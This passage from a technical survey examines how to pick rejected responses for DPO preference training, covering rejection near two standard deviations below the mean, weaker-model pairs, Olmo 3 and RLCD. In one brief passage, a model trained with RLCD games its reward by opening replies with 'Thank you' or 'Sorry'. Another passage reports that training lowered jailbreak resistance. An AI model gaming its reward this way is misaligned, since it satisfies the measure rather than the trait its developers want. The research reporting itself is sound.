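| Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Near $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Near $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Near $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| *Best and worst of only 5* | 16.6 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 31.0 |
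| *Before DPO* | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |

Rejecting a response near $\mu-2\sigma$ gave the best result in every column and became the paper's selection rule. It scored 0.7 to 5.0 points higher than rejecting the lowest-scoring response. Rejecting a response almost as good as the chosen one worked badly in every column.

The best position for the rejected response is less certain than the overall pattern. For the two Llama models, $\mu-\sigma$ did almost as well as $\mu-2\sigma$, with differences of 0.3 and 0.5 points. Each result comes from a single trained model, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 1.4 points that Wang and colleagues report on the same benchmark. The decline with more samples also did not hold for every model. With best-against-worst selection, going from 5 to 200 samples lowered the Llama instruct model's score by 2 points, left the base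 models' scores unchanged, and raised Mistral instruct's score by 2.5 points, so the firmer conclusion is that the extra samples did not reliably help.

The difference between the first two rows is still striking. If the 200 scores in a batch are normally distributed, only four or five lie below $\mu-2\sigma$, so the rule rejects roughly the fifth-worst response instead of the worst. That small change improved Llama instruct by 5 points. Xiao and colleagues also tried targets of $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, which did about as badly as the minimum. These results add little evidence, because the response nearest to those targets in a batch of 200 is usually the minimum itself.

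They attribute the result to overfitting. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They argue that the gap between the extreme scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so $\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where this $\sigma$ is the logistic function, flattens and the learning signal fades. But their calculation uses the reward model's scores for $r_w$ and $r_l$, whereas the DPO loss contains only implicit rewards.

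A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. A terrible response is easy to tell from an excellent one, so the implicit margin may grow quickly and shrink the pair's weight before the model has learned anything subtle. Scorer error would also produce the pattern in the table. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring responses would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xiao and colleagues do not describe those responses.

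### Applying the rule

Suppose a model writes 20 answers to one prompt and a judge gives them these scores:

1.0, 3.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.7, 5.8, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.5, 6.6, 6.8, 7.0, 7.2, 7.5, 8.1

The mean score is 5.8 and the standard deviation is 1.55, so the target score for the rejected response is $5.8-2\times1.55=2.7$. The nearest score is 3.0, so the rule pairs the response scoring 8.1 with the one scoring 3.0. Best-against-worst selection would pair it with the one scoring 1.0.

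In a batch this small, one broken sample can change which response the rule rejects. If the response that scored 1.0 were an empty string and the developer deleted it, the mean would rise to 6.05 and the standard deviation would fall to 1.12. The target would then be 3.8, and the rule would reject the response with the nearest score, 4.5.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a simpler method for everyday use. The developer draws 5 responses at random and rejects the lowest-scoring one, then takes the chosen response from the full batch of $n$. Xiao and colleagues use the lowest of 5 to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it averages 1.16$\sigma$ below the mean, which is closer to $\mu-\sigma$. Based on the figures in the table, this difference should lower the Llama models' results slightly and the Mistral models' results by about 2 points.

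With this recipe, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, though Llama instruct dropped slightly after 100. Only the chosen response gets better as $n$ grows, so this agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. A second reward model gave a similar curve for Llama instruct, with a plateau at the end.

The gain is modest for the amount of sampling it requires. With 400 samples per prompt and a rejected response near $\mu-2\sigma$, Llama instruct reached 49.1%. Ordinary best-against-worst DPO with 5 samples reached 48.2% in the earlier study whose set-up Xiao and colleagues followed, but only 45.2% when they repeated it.

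### Earlier evidence from mathematics

*TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) had already found that a model learned most from moderately bad responses. The study started with about 10,800 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight more solutions per problem by continuing from intermediate steps of the correct one. ChatGPT scored all ten from −100 to 100, using the correct solution as a reference.

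Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on four sets of pairs. The chosen responses were correct solutions in every set, and the rejected ones were incorrect solutions with an average score of 7, 56, 75 or 86. A moderate average worked best on two benchmarks of word problems. They suggest that the lowest-scoring solutions have too little in common with the correct one to be instructive, while the highest-scoring ones are too similar to it. The highest-scoring solutions may do worse partly because the tokens they share with the correct one cancel in the gradient, and solutions that branch off late differ only in their last few steps.

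This supports a middle position but not the two-standard-deviation rule. Scores across the dataset had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 69, so $\mu-2\sigma$ would be about −85. The moderate sets, at 56 and 75, are at or above the overall mean. The sets also overlapped heavily, with a standard deviation of 68 in the lowest one.

Liao and colleagues' method, tree preference optimization, trains on the whole ranked list of solutions, so it doesn't require choosing which one to reject. It raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average over four mathematics benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.4%, compared with 50.9% for DPO. Part of the advantage over DPO may come from using more solutions per problem.

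### The ideal rejected distribution

These experiments compare positions in a batch by trial and error. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, instead derive the distribution that the rejected responses should come from. Let $\pi^*$ be the target, the policy that the developer would like to end up with, and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected responses. For a fixed prompt, their result is

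$$\pi_l(y)\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

Dividing by the target's probability gives more weight among the rejected to responses that the target should produce less often than the reference model does. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chosen responses are samples from the reference model. This is roughly true if the developer has first fine-tuned that model on them.
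- The rejected responses are independent samples from $\pi_l$.
- The label depends only on the source. A sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ counts as better than one from $\pi_l$, whatever the two responses contain.
- Every response has some probability under each distribution, and the pairs are numerous enough to cover all of them.
- Training reaches the minimum of the DPO loss.

The derivation starts with two different responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each source. The probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

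$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\pi_l(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)$ turns this into the Bradley–Terry form:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}\right).$$

The labels therefore behave as if each response had the quality score $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l)$. DPO fits its implicit reward to that score, up to a constant $C$, so at the minimum of the loss

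$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}+C.$$

Won and colleagues start from the policy the developer wants, $\pi^*$, and find the data that would make $\pi_\theta$ equal to it. Substituting $\pi^*$ for $\pi_\theta$ and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the formula. Pan and colleagues derived the same relation, with $\pi_w=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but they start from the data and solve for the policy.

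A case with three possible responses shows what the formula recommends when $\beta=1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2/\pi^*$ | Ideal $\pi_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.33 |

The developer wants the model to produce A more often, yet A is the rejected response in 30% of pairs. Its probability still rises because it is the chosen response in 50%. In pairs of A and B, A is chosen about 68% of the time. If A were never rejected, its ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_l$ would be infinite, and the policy that minimises the loss would produce only A. Because A is sometimes rejected, training raises its probability only to 0.7.

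The formula does not single out the worst response. B appears among the rejected responses more often than C because B is more common to begin with, even though the target cuts C by half and B by only a third.

With the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the ideal distribution is about (0.48, 0.31, 0.21), almost the same as the reference model's (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In theory this slight difference is enough, because a low $\beta$ amplifies it. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, which may be why much wider gaps worked better for Xiao and colleagues.

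### What the formula can't do

Sampling from this $\pi_l$ requires knowing the target policy $\pi^*$, and a developer who already had that policy would not need to train one. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating the target, for example by repeated refinement with a strong teacher model.

The paper tests the theory on artificial distributions over a fixed set of classes, where the target can be chosen. DPO comes closer to the target than four competing losses, which confirms the algebra. The paper also trains Mistral-7B on two real datasets, but those experiments compare forms of the reward and do not draw rejected responses from the ideal distribution. The formula has therefore not been tested directly on a language model.

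It also doesn't describe best-against-worst selection, because the highest-scoring of $n$ samples is not a typical sample from the reference model, and the scores determine the labels.

A reward model can stand in for the unknown target. If the target is the policy that RLHF aims for, then $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Putting this into the formula makes $\beta$ cancel:

$$\pi_l(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)}.$$

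A developer could take one ordinary sample as the chosen response, draw a separate batch from the reference model, and pick the rejected response from that batch at random with weights $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is a response's score. Responses with lower scores would be more likely to be rejected.

However, the outcome depends on the units of $r$, and reward models use different scales. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts. Under ArmoRM, the standard deviations for the two prompts were 0.004 and 0.010, while under Skywork, their second reward model, they were 3.7 and 5.4. With ArmoRM's raw scores, a response two standard deviations below the mean would be at most 2% more likely to be rejected than an average one, so the choice would be almost random. With Skywork's, it would be at least 1,600 times as likely, and the rejected response would nearly always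 come from the very bottom of the batch.

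## Taking the rejected response from a weaker model

Ranking samples requires scoring every response. A developer can avoid this by using two models, one known to be stronger than the other. The stronger model writes every chosen response and the weaker model writes every rejected one, and no judge evaluates the individual pairs.

The model that writes the chosen response can also be fairly weak. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can improve by training on the difference between two responses, which they call the delta, even if both are worse than its own. This conflicts with the warning in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* about chosen responses that are worse than the model's own.

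Their first test used the UltraFeedback preference dataset, with every response removed if it came from a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the original model with DPO instead, on the remaining pairs of chosen and rejected responses, raised the average to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 with fine-tuning and 59.0 with DPO.

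### Two small models in place of a judge

The main experiment simplified Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for turning a Llama 3 base model into an assistant. In Tülu 3's preference stage, a pool of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answers about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected response.

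Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and replaced the rest:

1. They removed repeated prompts, which left 264,806.
2. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct answered every prompt. These answers are the chosen responses.
3. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next smaller model in the same family, answered the same prompts. These answers are the rejected responses.
4. They trained the 8B model on the pairs with DPO for one epoch, in batches of 32.

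They used a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so they could set $\beta$ to 5 or 10 instead of 0.1. For a 700-token response, $\beta=5$ multiplies the total log-ratio by about 0.007.

The researchers built two more datasets in the same way from other small models. The table gives the results on 11 benchmarks and shows three of them separately. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The second column gives the benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

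| Training pairs | Chosen model's average | Average after DPO | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

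The best of the three datasets did as well as the original one, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The lead of 0.4 points means little because it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, and the score of 63.4 is from the best of five random seeds. Geng and colleagues adopted the practice of reporting the best seed from Tülu 3.

The second row is more surprising because its chosen responses came from a model 11.4 points worse than the student, yet the student still gained 2.1 points. The same happened on individual benchmarks. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the student, but training on pairs with its answers as the chosen responses raised the student's score to 81.5.

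The recipe also improved a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with the much more expensive dataset its developers made for it.

### Model size as a label

A larger model does not always write the better answer, so some pairs have the wrong label. To estimate how many, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs in their best dataset. It chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 for always preferring the larger model's answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's labels favoured longer answers, which AlpacaEval's length correction then penalised.

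Agreement with a judge is weaker evidence than agreement with a known correct answer. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested the size rule on questions with known correct answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In those pairs, the size rule picked the right answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search tasks, but only about 66% of the time for reasoning tasks.

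DPO can tolerate such errors because it trains on the whole dataset. If 66 informative pairs push towards correct answers and 34 push away, the average push is still towards correct answers, though weaker. The errors do more harm if they follow a pattern, such as when the larger model is consistently wrong about one kind of problem.

### Tests with the order reversed

Preference training might improve a model for reasons unrelated to the difference between the responses. Geng and colleagues tested this using an artificial measure of quality, the number of sections with a bold heading. When asked to include such sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers had it write answers with exactly two or exactly three, and trained it on 16,384 examples.

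| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning brought the model's number of sections down towards three. DPO pushed it far past three, until the model was putting nearly every word in bold. The formula from Pan and colleagues would suggest this result, since it multiplies the model's existing tendencies by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. Bold headings are more common among the chosen responses, and the ratio doesn't include a target of three.

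The result is the clearest evidence for delta learning, but it also shows a risk of the method. A direction of improvement doesn't specify where to stop. Getting more answers right is always an improvement, but most other differences between two models, such as more detail or formatting, help only up to a point.

A second test used pairs that differed in general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when the preference was reversed, and to 62.7 when the model was instead fine-tuned on its own answers. The drop after reversal makes the 0.4-point gain more credible, but self-written chosen responses clearly helped much less here than the Qwen pairs helped Tülu.

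### How large the quality gap should be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues generated a dataset from each pair, using 100,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. A dataset's quality gap is the difference between its two models' average scores.

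The benchmark average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve. Past that point, using an even weaker model to write the rejected responses brings no further gain.

Three datasets did worse than the curve predicts. In one, the 1.5B model wrote the chosen responses, and the student improved less than the gap would predict, probably because that model is so much weaker than the student. In the other two, the 72B model's responses were preferred over those of the 32B or the 14B model, and the student ended up below its starting score. Training on these two datasets lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, which Geng and colleagues suspect is especially damaging when both are better than what the student writes.

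They also compared chosen responses of different quality, using the best dataset for each size of model that wrote them. With DPO, improving the chosen responses added little once they were about as good as the student's own. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, kept giving better results as the responses improved, and it helped only when they came from a model stronger than the student. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

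This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters most. Their pairs may already have been on the plateau, where a worse rejected response adds nothing, but that would not explain why better chosen responses helped so much more in their study than in the Qwen study. The difference may come from the tests, since Pan and colleagues used AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks.

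The threshold of 0.55 is specific to this setting because it depends on GPT-4o's scoring and comes from one student and one family of response writers.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector. A model applies the same rule with its own vector $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

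The argument uses a student $\theta_0$, a teacher $\theta_c$ that supplies the chosen labels, and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ that supplies the rejected ones. Their cosines with the truth are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, with $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$. The argument has five steps.

1. The student gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, and training minimises $-(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x))$. This is a simplified preference loss without DPO's reference model or its weight.
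2. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. Subtracting the rejected label's gradient from the chosen label's cancels the $\sigma$ term, so each pair moves the student in the direction $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. Pairs on which the teachers agree have no effect.
3. Averaged over all inputs, this movement points along $v=\theta_c/\lVert\theta_c\rVert-\theta_r/\lVert\theta_r\rVert$, the difference between the two teachers' directions.
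4. The component of $v$ along the truth is $\langle v,\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are.
5. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and can spoil the result. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three unit-length vectors at right angles to $\theta^*$. These parts cause all the mistakes. The student's accuracy begins to rise exactly when

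$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term does harm if the stronger teacher's errors resemble the student's more than the weaker teacher's do, because training then reinforces mistakes the student already makes.

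In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the second term is close to zero for randomly drawn teachers. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

In the same example, the highest accuracy the student can reach depends heavily on the errors. Training moves the student along the line $\theta_0+\lambda v$, so elementary geometry gives this maximum. In each row of the table, the named errors point in the same direction, and the remaining errors are at right angles to them.

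| Whose errors are alike | Highest accuracy on the line |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 80.2% |
| The two teachers' | 87.4% |
| The weaker teacher's and the student's | 87.4% |
| The stronger teacher's and the student's | 80.0%, falling from the first step |

When the errors are unrelated, the case the theorem's main corollary covers, the student gains 0.2 percentage points. The theorem therefore shows that two weak teachers can improve a student, but it doesn't explain gains as large as Tülu's.

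The second row may be closer to what happens with language models. Errors that both teachers share cancel in the difference $v$, and two models from the same family probably share many errors because their training data is similar. If so, models from the same family make better pairs than unrelated models with the same quality gap. The third row supports using the student's ordinary output as the rejected response, because that output contains the student's own faults.

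The theorem also requires training to stop in time. In the first row, a student that continued along the line forever would end up with an accuracy of about 57%, because its direction would become that of $v$ and it would lose all its original knowledge.

### Olmo 3 and other uses

The most prominent use so far is in Ai2's own Olmo 3 models. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the developers trained the Think versions, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with reasoning switched on. The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that mentioned another model's identity. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought an incorrect one might provide a useful contrast.

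Olmo 3 does without a judge partly because the earlier Tülu 3 pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few models with openly visible reasoning existed. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning also made Olmo 3 worse, which suggested that imitation alone would no longer help. The same reasoning became useful again when it was paired with much weaker reasoning as the rejected response.

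| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, after DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

Models of both sizes improved at mathematics, programming and logic but got worse at following exact instructions. Later reinforcement learning more than made up for that decline. The developers found early stopping important and tuned the number of preference pairs.

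The Olmo 3 results show that a model can still learn from the contrast between responses when imitating them no longer helps. Unlike the Tülu experiment, they do not show that a model can learn from responses worse than its own, because both Olmo 3 models scored below Qwen3 32B on all five benchmarks in the table before DPO.

For the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, the developers combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge, and each kind added to the gains from the other. According to slides from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the developers also made sure that the pool for the judged pairs included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one, which widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

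*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested reasoning with weaker teachers, using a 7B model for the chosen responses and a 3B model for the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the 7B model's reasoning made the student worse, but the paper concludes that delta learning still works in this setting.

Others have reused Olmo 3's pairs with mixed success. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a few of many specialised sub-networks. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on these pairs at first made the model less accurate. The cause was a mechanism for spreading tokens evenly over the sub-networks, which the developers had set up for the faster learning of earlier training stages. DPO changed the main sub-network for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, but for only 5% with it off. After the developers switched it off, DPO improved the model's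 responses without harming its reasoning.

### What the benchmark average leaves out

The 6.2-point rise in the Tülu experiment is an average over very different changes. AlpacaEval rose by 23.9 points, more than a third of the total increase. MATH and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each gained about 11 points. BigBenchHard, which measures general reasoning, hardly changed, going from 69.2 to 69.4.

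Safety got worse. The student's average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into answering harmful requests) fell from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, averaging 57.6 against the smaller model's 71.1. The pairs are therefore in the wrong order for this trait, because the chosen responses come from the less resistant model.

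That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet the Llama pairs also lowered the student's average, to 82.0. The researchers suggest that the prompts, which all these datasets share, may be part of the cause. A developer who labels responses by model size should first check which of the two models is better at each trait that matters, because the stronger model overall may be worse at some of them.

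Planned tests miss some of the changes that preference training causes. Ai2 describes an analysis of Olmo's preference data that found a regression on harmful requests, which is a known risk. The analysis also found that training had made the model more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Other students and other pairs

Most of the evidence so far comes from students built on Llama 3 and from researchers with ties to Ai2. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried the method on a wider range of models and got much weaker results. They started from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with five pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model: two pairs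 from Qwen3, two from OLMo 2 and one from Gemma 2.

They also built a dataset from the responses of nine models, without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on three benchmarks, and for each prompt drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows the change in the average score over seven benchmarks.

| Student | Many models and a judge | Nine models, no judge | Single pair, mean of five |
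|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +1.45 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +2.00 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.54 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

OLMo 2 1B, the student the prompts were meant for, gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the original data but lost 0.14 on average from the single model pairs. A small quality gap is unlikely to explain this, because one of the five pairs took its chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and its rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the same two models that Olmo 3 used, though here with reasoning switched off. Training on this pair changed the scores of the four students in the table by between −0.14 and +0.32 points.

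Curci and colleagues blame the other differences between a large and a small model. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule based only on bullet points identifies the chosen response 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this cue. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with the 0.6B model. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but a simple classifier using 11 formatting features could still distinguish two of the models fairly well by their answers to school mathematics problems, and it separated another pair of models perfectly.

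The training records fit this explanation. Reward accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data, although the students learned less that was useful. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and train again, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect. The nine-model dataset is a partial test, because mixing responses from several models makes any one model's habits a less reliable cue. Three of the four students improved with it, mainly at following instructions. But the dataset also changed which models wrote the chosen responses, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

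The two studies used different students and training settings. The Tülu experiment used batches of 32 and gave the student between about 3,000 and 8,000 updates, depending on the number of pairs, while Curci and colleagues used batches of 128 and stopped after 1,000 updates. In the Tülu experiment, the rejected responses averaged 777 tokens and the chosen ones 709, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the limit. Curci and colleagues discarded all answers that reached the limit, and their chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. Training on the Qwen 2.5 pairs therefore did not generally reward longer answers, whereas a student trained on the Qwen3 pairs could lower its loss by writing more, to the extent that the length-normalised loss allows.

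## Prompting for a worse response or damaging a good one

Responses from two models differ in many ways besides quality, as the Qwen3 pairs showed. A developer can avoid most of these differences by generating both responses with one model and prompting it to make one of them bad, either by telling it to answer badly or by asking for an answer that deserves only 3 out of 10. Another option is to take a good answer and make a worse version by adding a mistake. With these methods, the developer knows in advance which response should be worse, so no judge has to compare them, and can choose a flaw that matches the trait being taught.

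### Opposing prompts

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, introduced the method to train a raw language model, one without any chat training, to be harmless or helpful. The name stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer takes a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply, and makes two copies.
2. One copy gets a short description of a good reply, and the other a short description of a bad one.
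3. The same model writes a reply to each copy.
4. The reply to the positive prompt becomes the chosen response and the reply to the negative prompt becomes the rejected one.
5. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward.

For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of brief descriptions, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" and "(harmful, unhelpful response)", and inserted one at random just before the reply. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, which sharpened the contrast.

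They give two rules for writing such prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to produce the trait, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. They often found it more worthwhile to work on the second rule, because even small hints affected the model's output. A negative prompt can also target a single fault. For story outlines, one negative prompt introduced the response as a "very generic outline" to make it dull, and another introduced it as an outline on a slightly different topic to make it irrelevant.

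In one example, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about a person. The chosen reply warns that the claim is probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life. The rejected reply urges the user to go ahead, even though nothing justifies the claim. Training on this pair teaches the model to discourage the harmful act. Without the added descriptions, both of the model's replies helped the user, so a judge could only have picked between two bad answers.

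### What labels from the prompt can and can't do

Because the label depends on which prompt produced a reply rather than on the reply's quality, some labels are wrong. Training can still work despite scattered errors, as it does when replies are labeled by the size of the model that wrote them.

Won and colleagues' derivation for labels that depend only on the source also applies here. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two prompts, a reward model that fits the pairs perfectly gives a reply the score

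$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid p_+)}{\pi(y\mid p_-)}+C.$$

Any feature that is more common under the positive prompt than the negative one raises a reply's score, whether or not it is part of the trait. For example, if 30% of replies to the positive prompt began with "Sorry" but only 3% of replies to the negative prompt did, that opening alone would add $\log 10$, or about 2.3 points, to a reply's score.

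Yang and colleagues ran into this problem. When their descriptions mentioned politeness, the model quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of the mentions of politeness. In a separate experiment with descriptions that covered only harmlessness, the trained model often gave harmless but irrelevant replies.

The RLCD paper compares RLCD with two other methods. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model writes two replies to the same plain prompt and then judges which is better. Context distillation fine-tunes the model on replies to the positive prompt and uses no rejected responses. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the data, and the trained model was always LLaMA-7B. For each test, people rated 200 comparisons and GPT-4 judged 1,000. The two methods' human scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The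 table gives RLCD's average human score, followed by the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD.

| Data from | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 (84.8%) | 5.88 (85.4%) | 5.97 (78.5%) |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 4.51 (69.7%) | 5.73 (89.5%) | 5.67 (71.8%) |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 (60.3%) | 4.51 (47.8%) | 4.76 (35.9%) |
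| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 4.80 (64.5%) | 5.72 (74.9%) | 5.78 (62.2%) |

RLCD's large lead over RLAIF almost disappeared when the bigger model generated and judged the data. Another experiment, in which Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the model relabel them, suggests that the judge was the reason. When LLaMA-7B was the judge, GPT-4 preferred the outputs of the model trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. When LLaMA-30B was the judge, the figure was 36% to 55%. Labeling responses by the prompt that produced them is therefore most useful to a developer without a good judge, and models from 2023 are poor judges by current standards.

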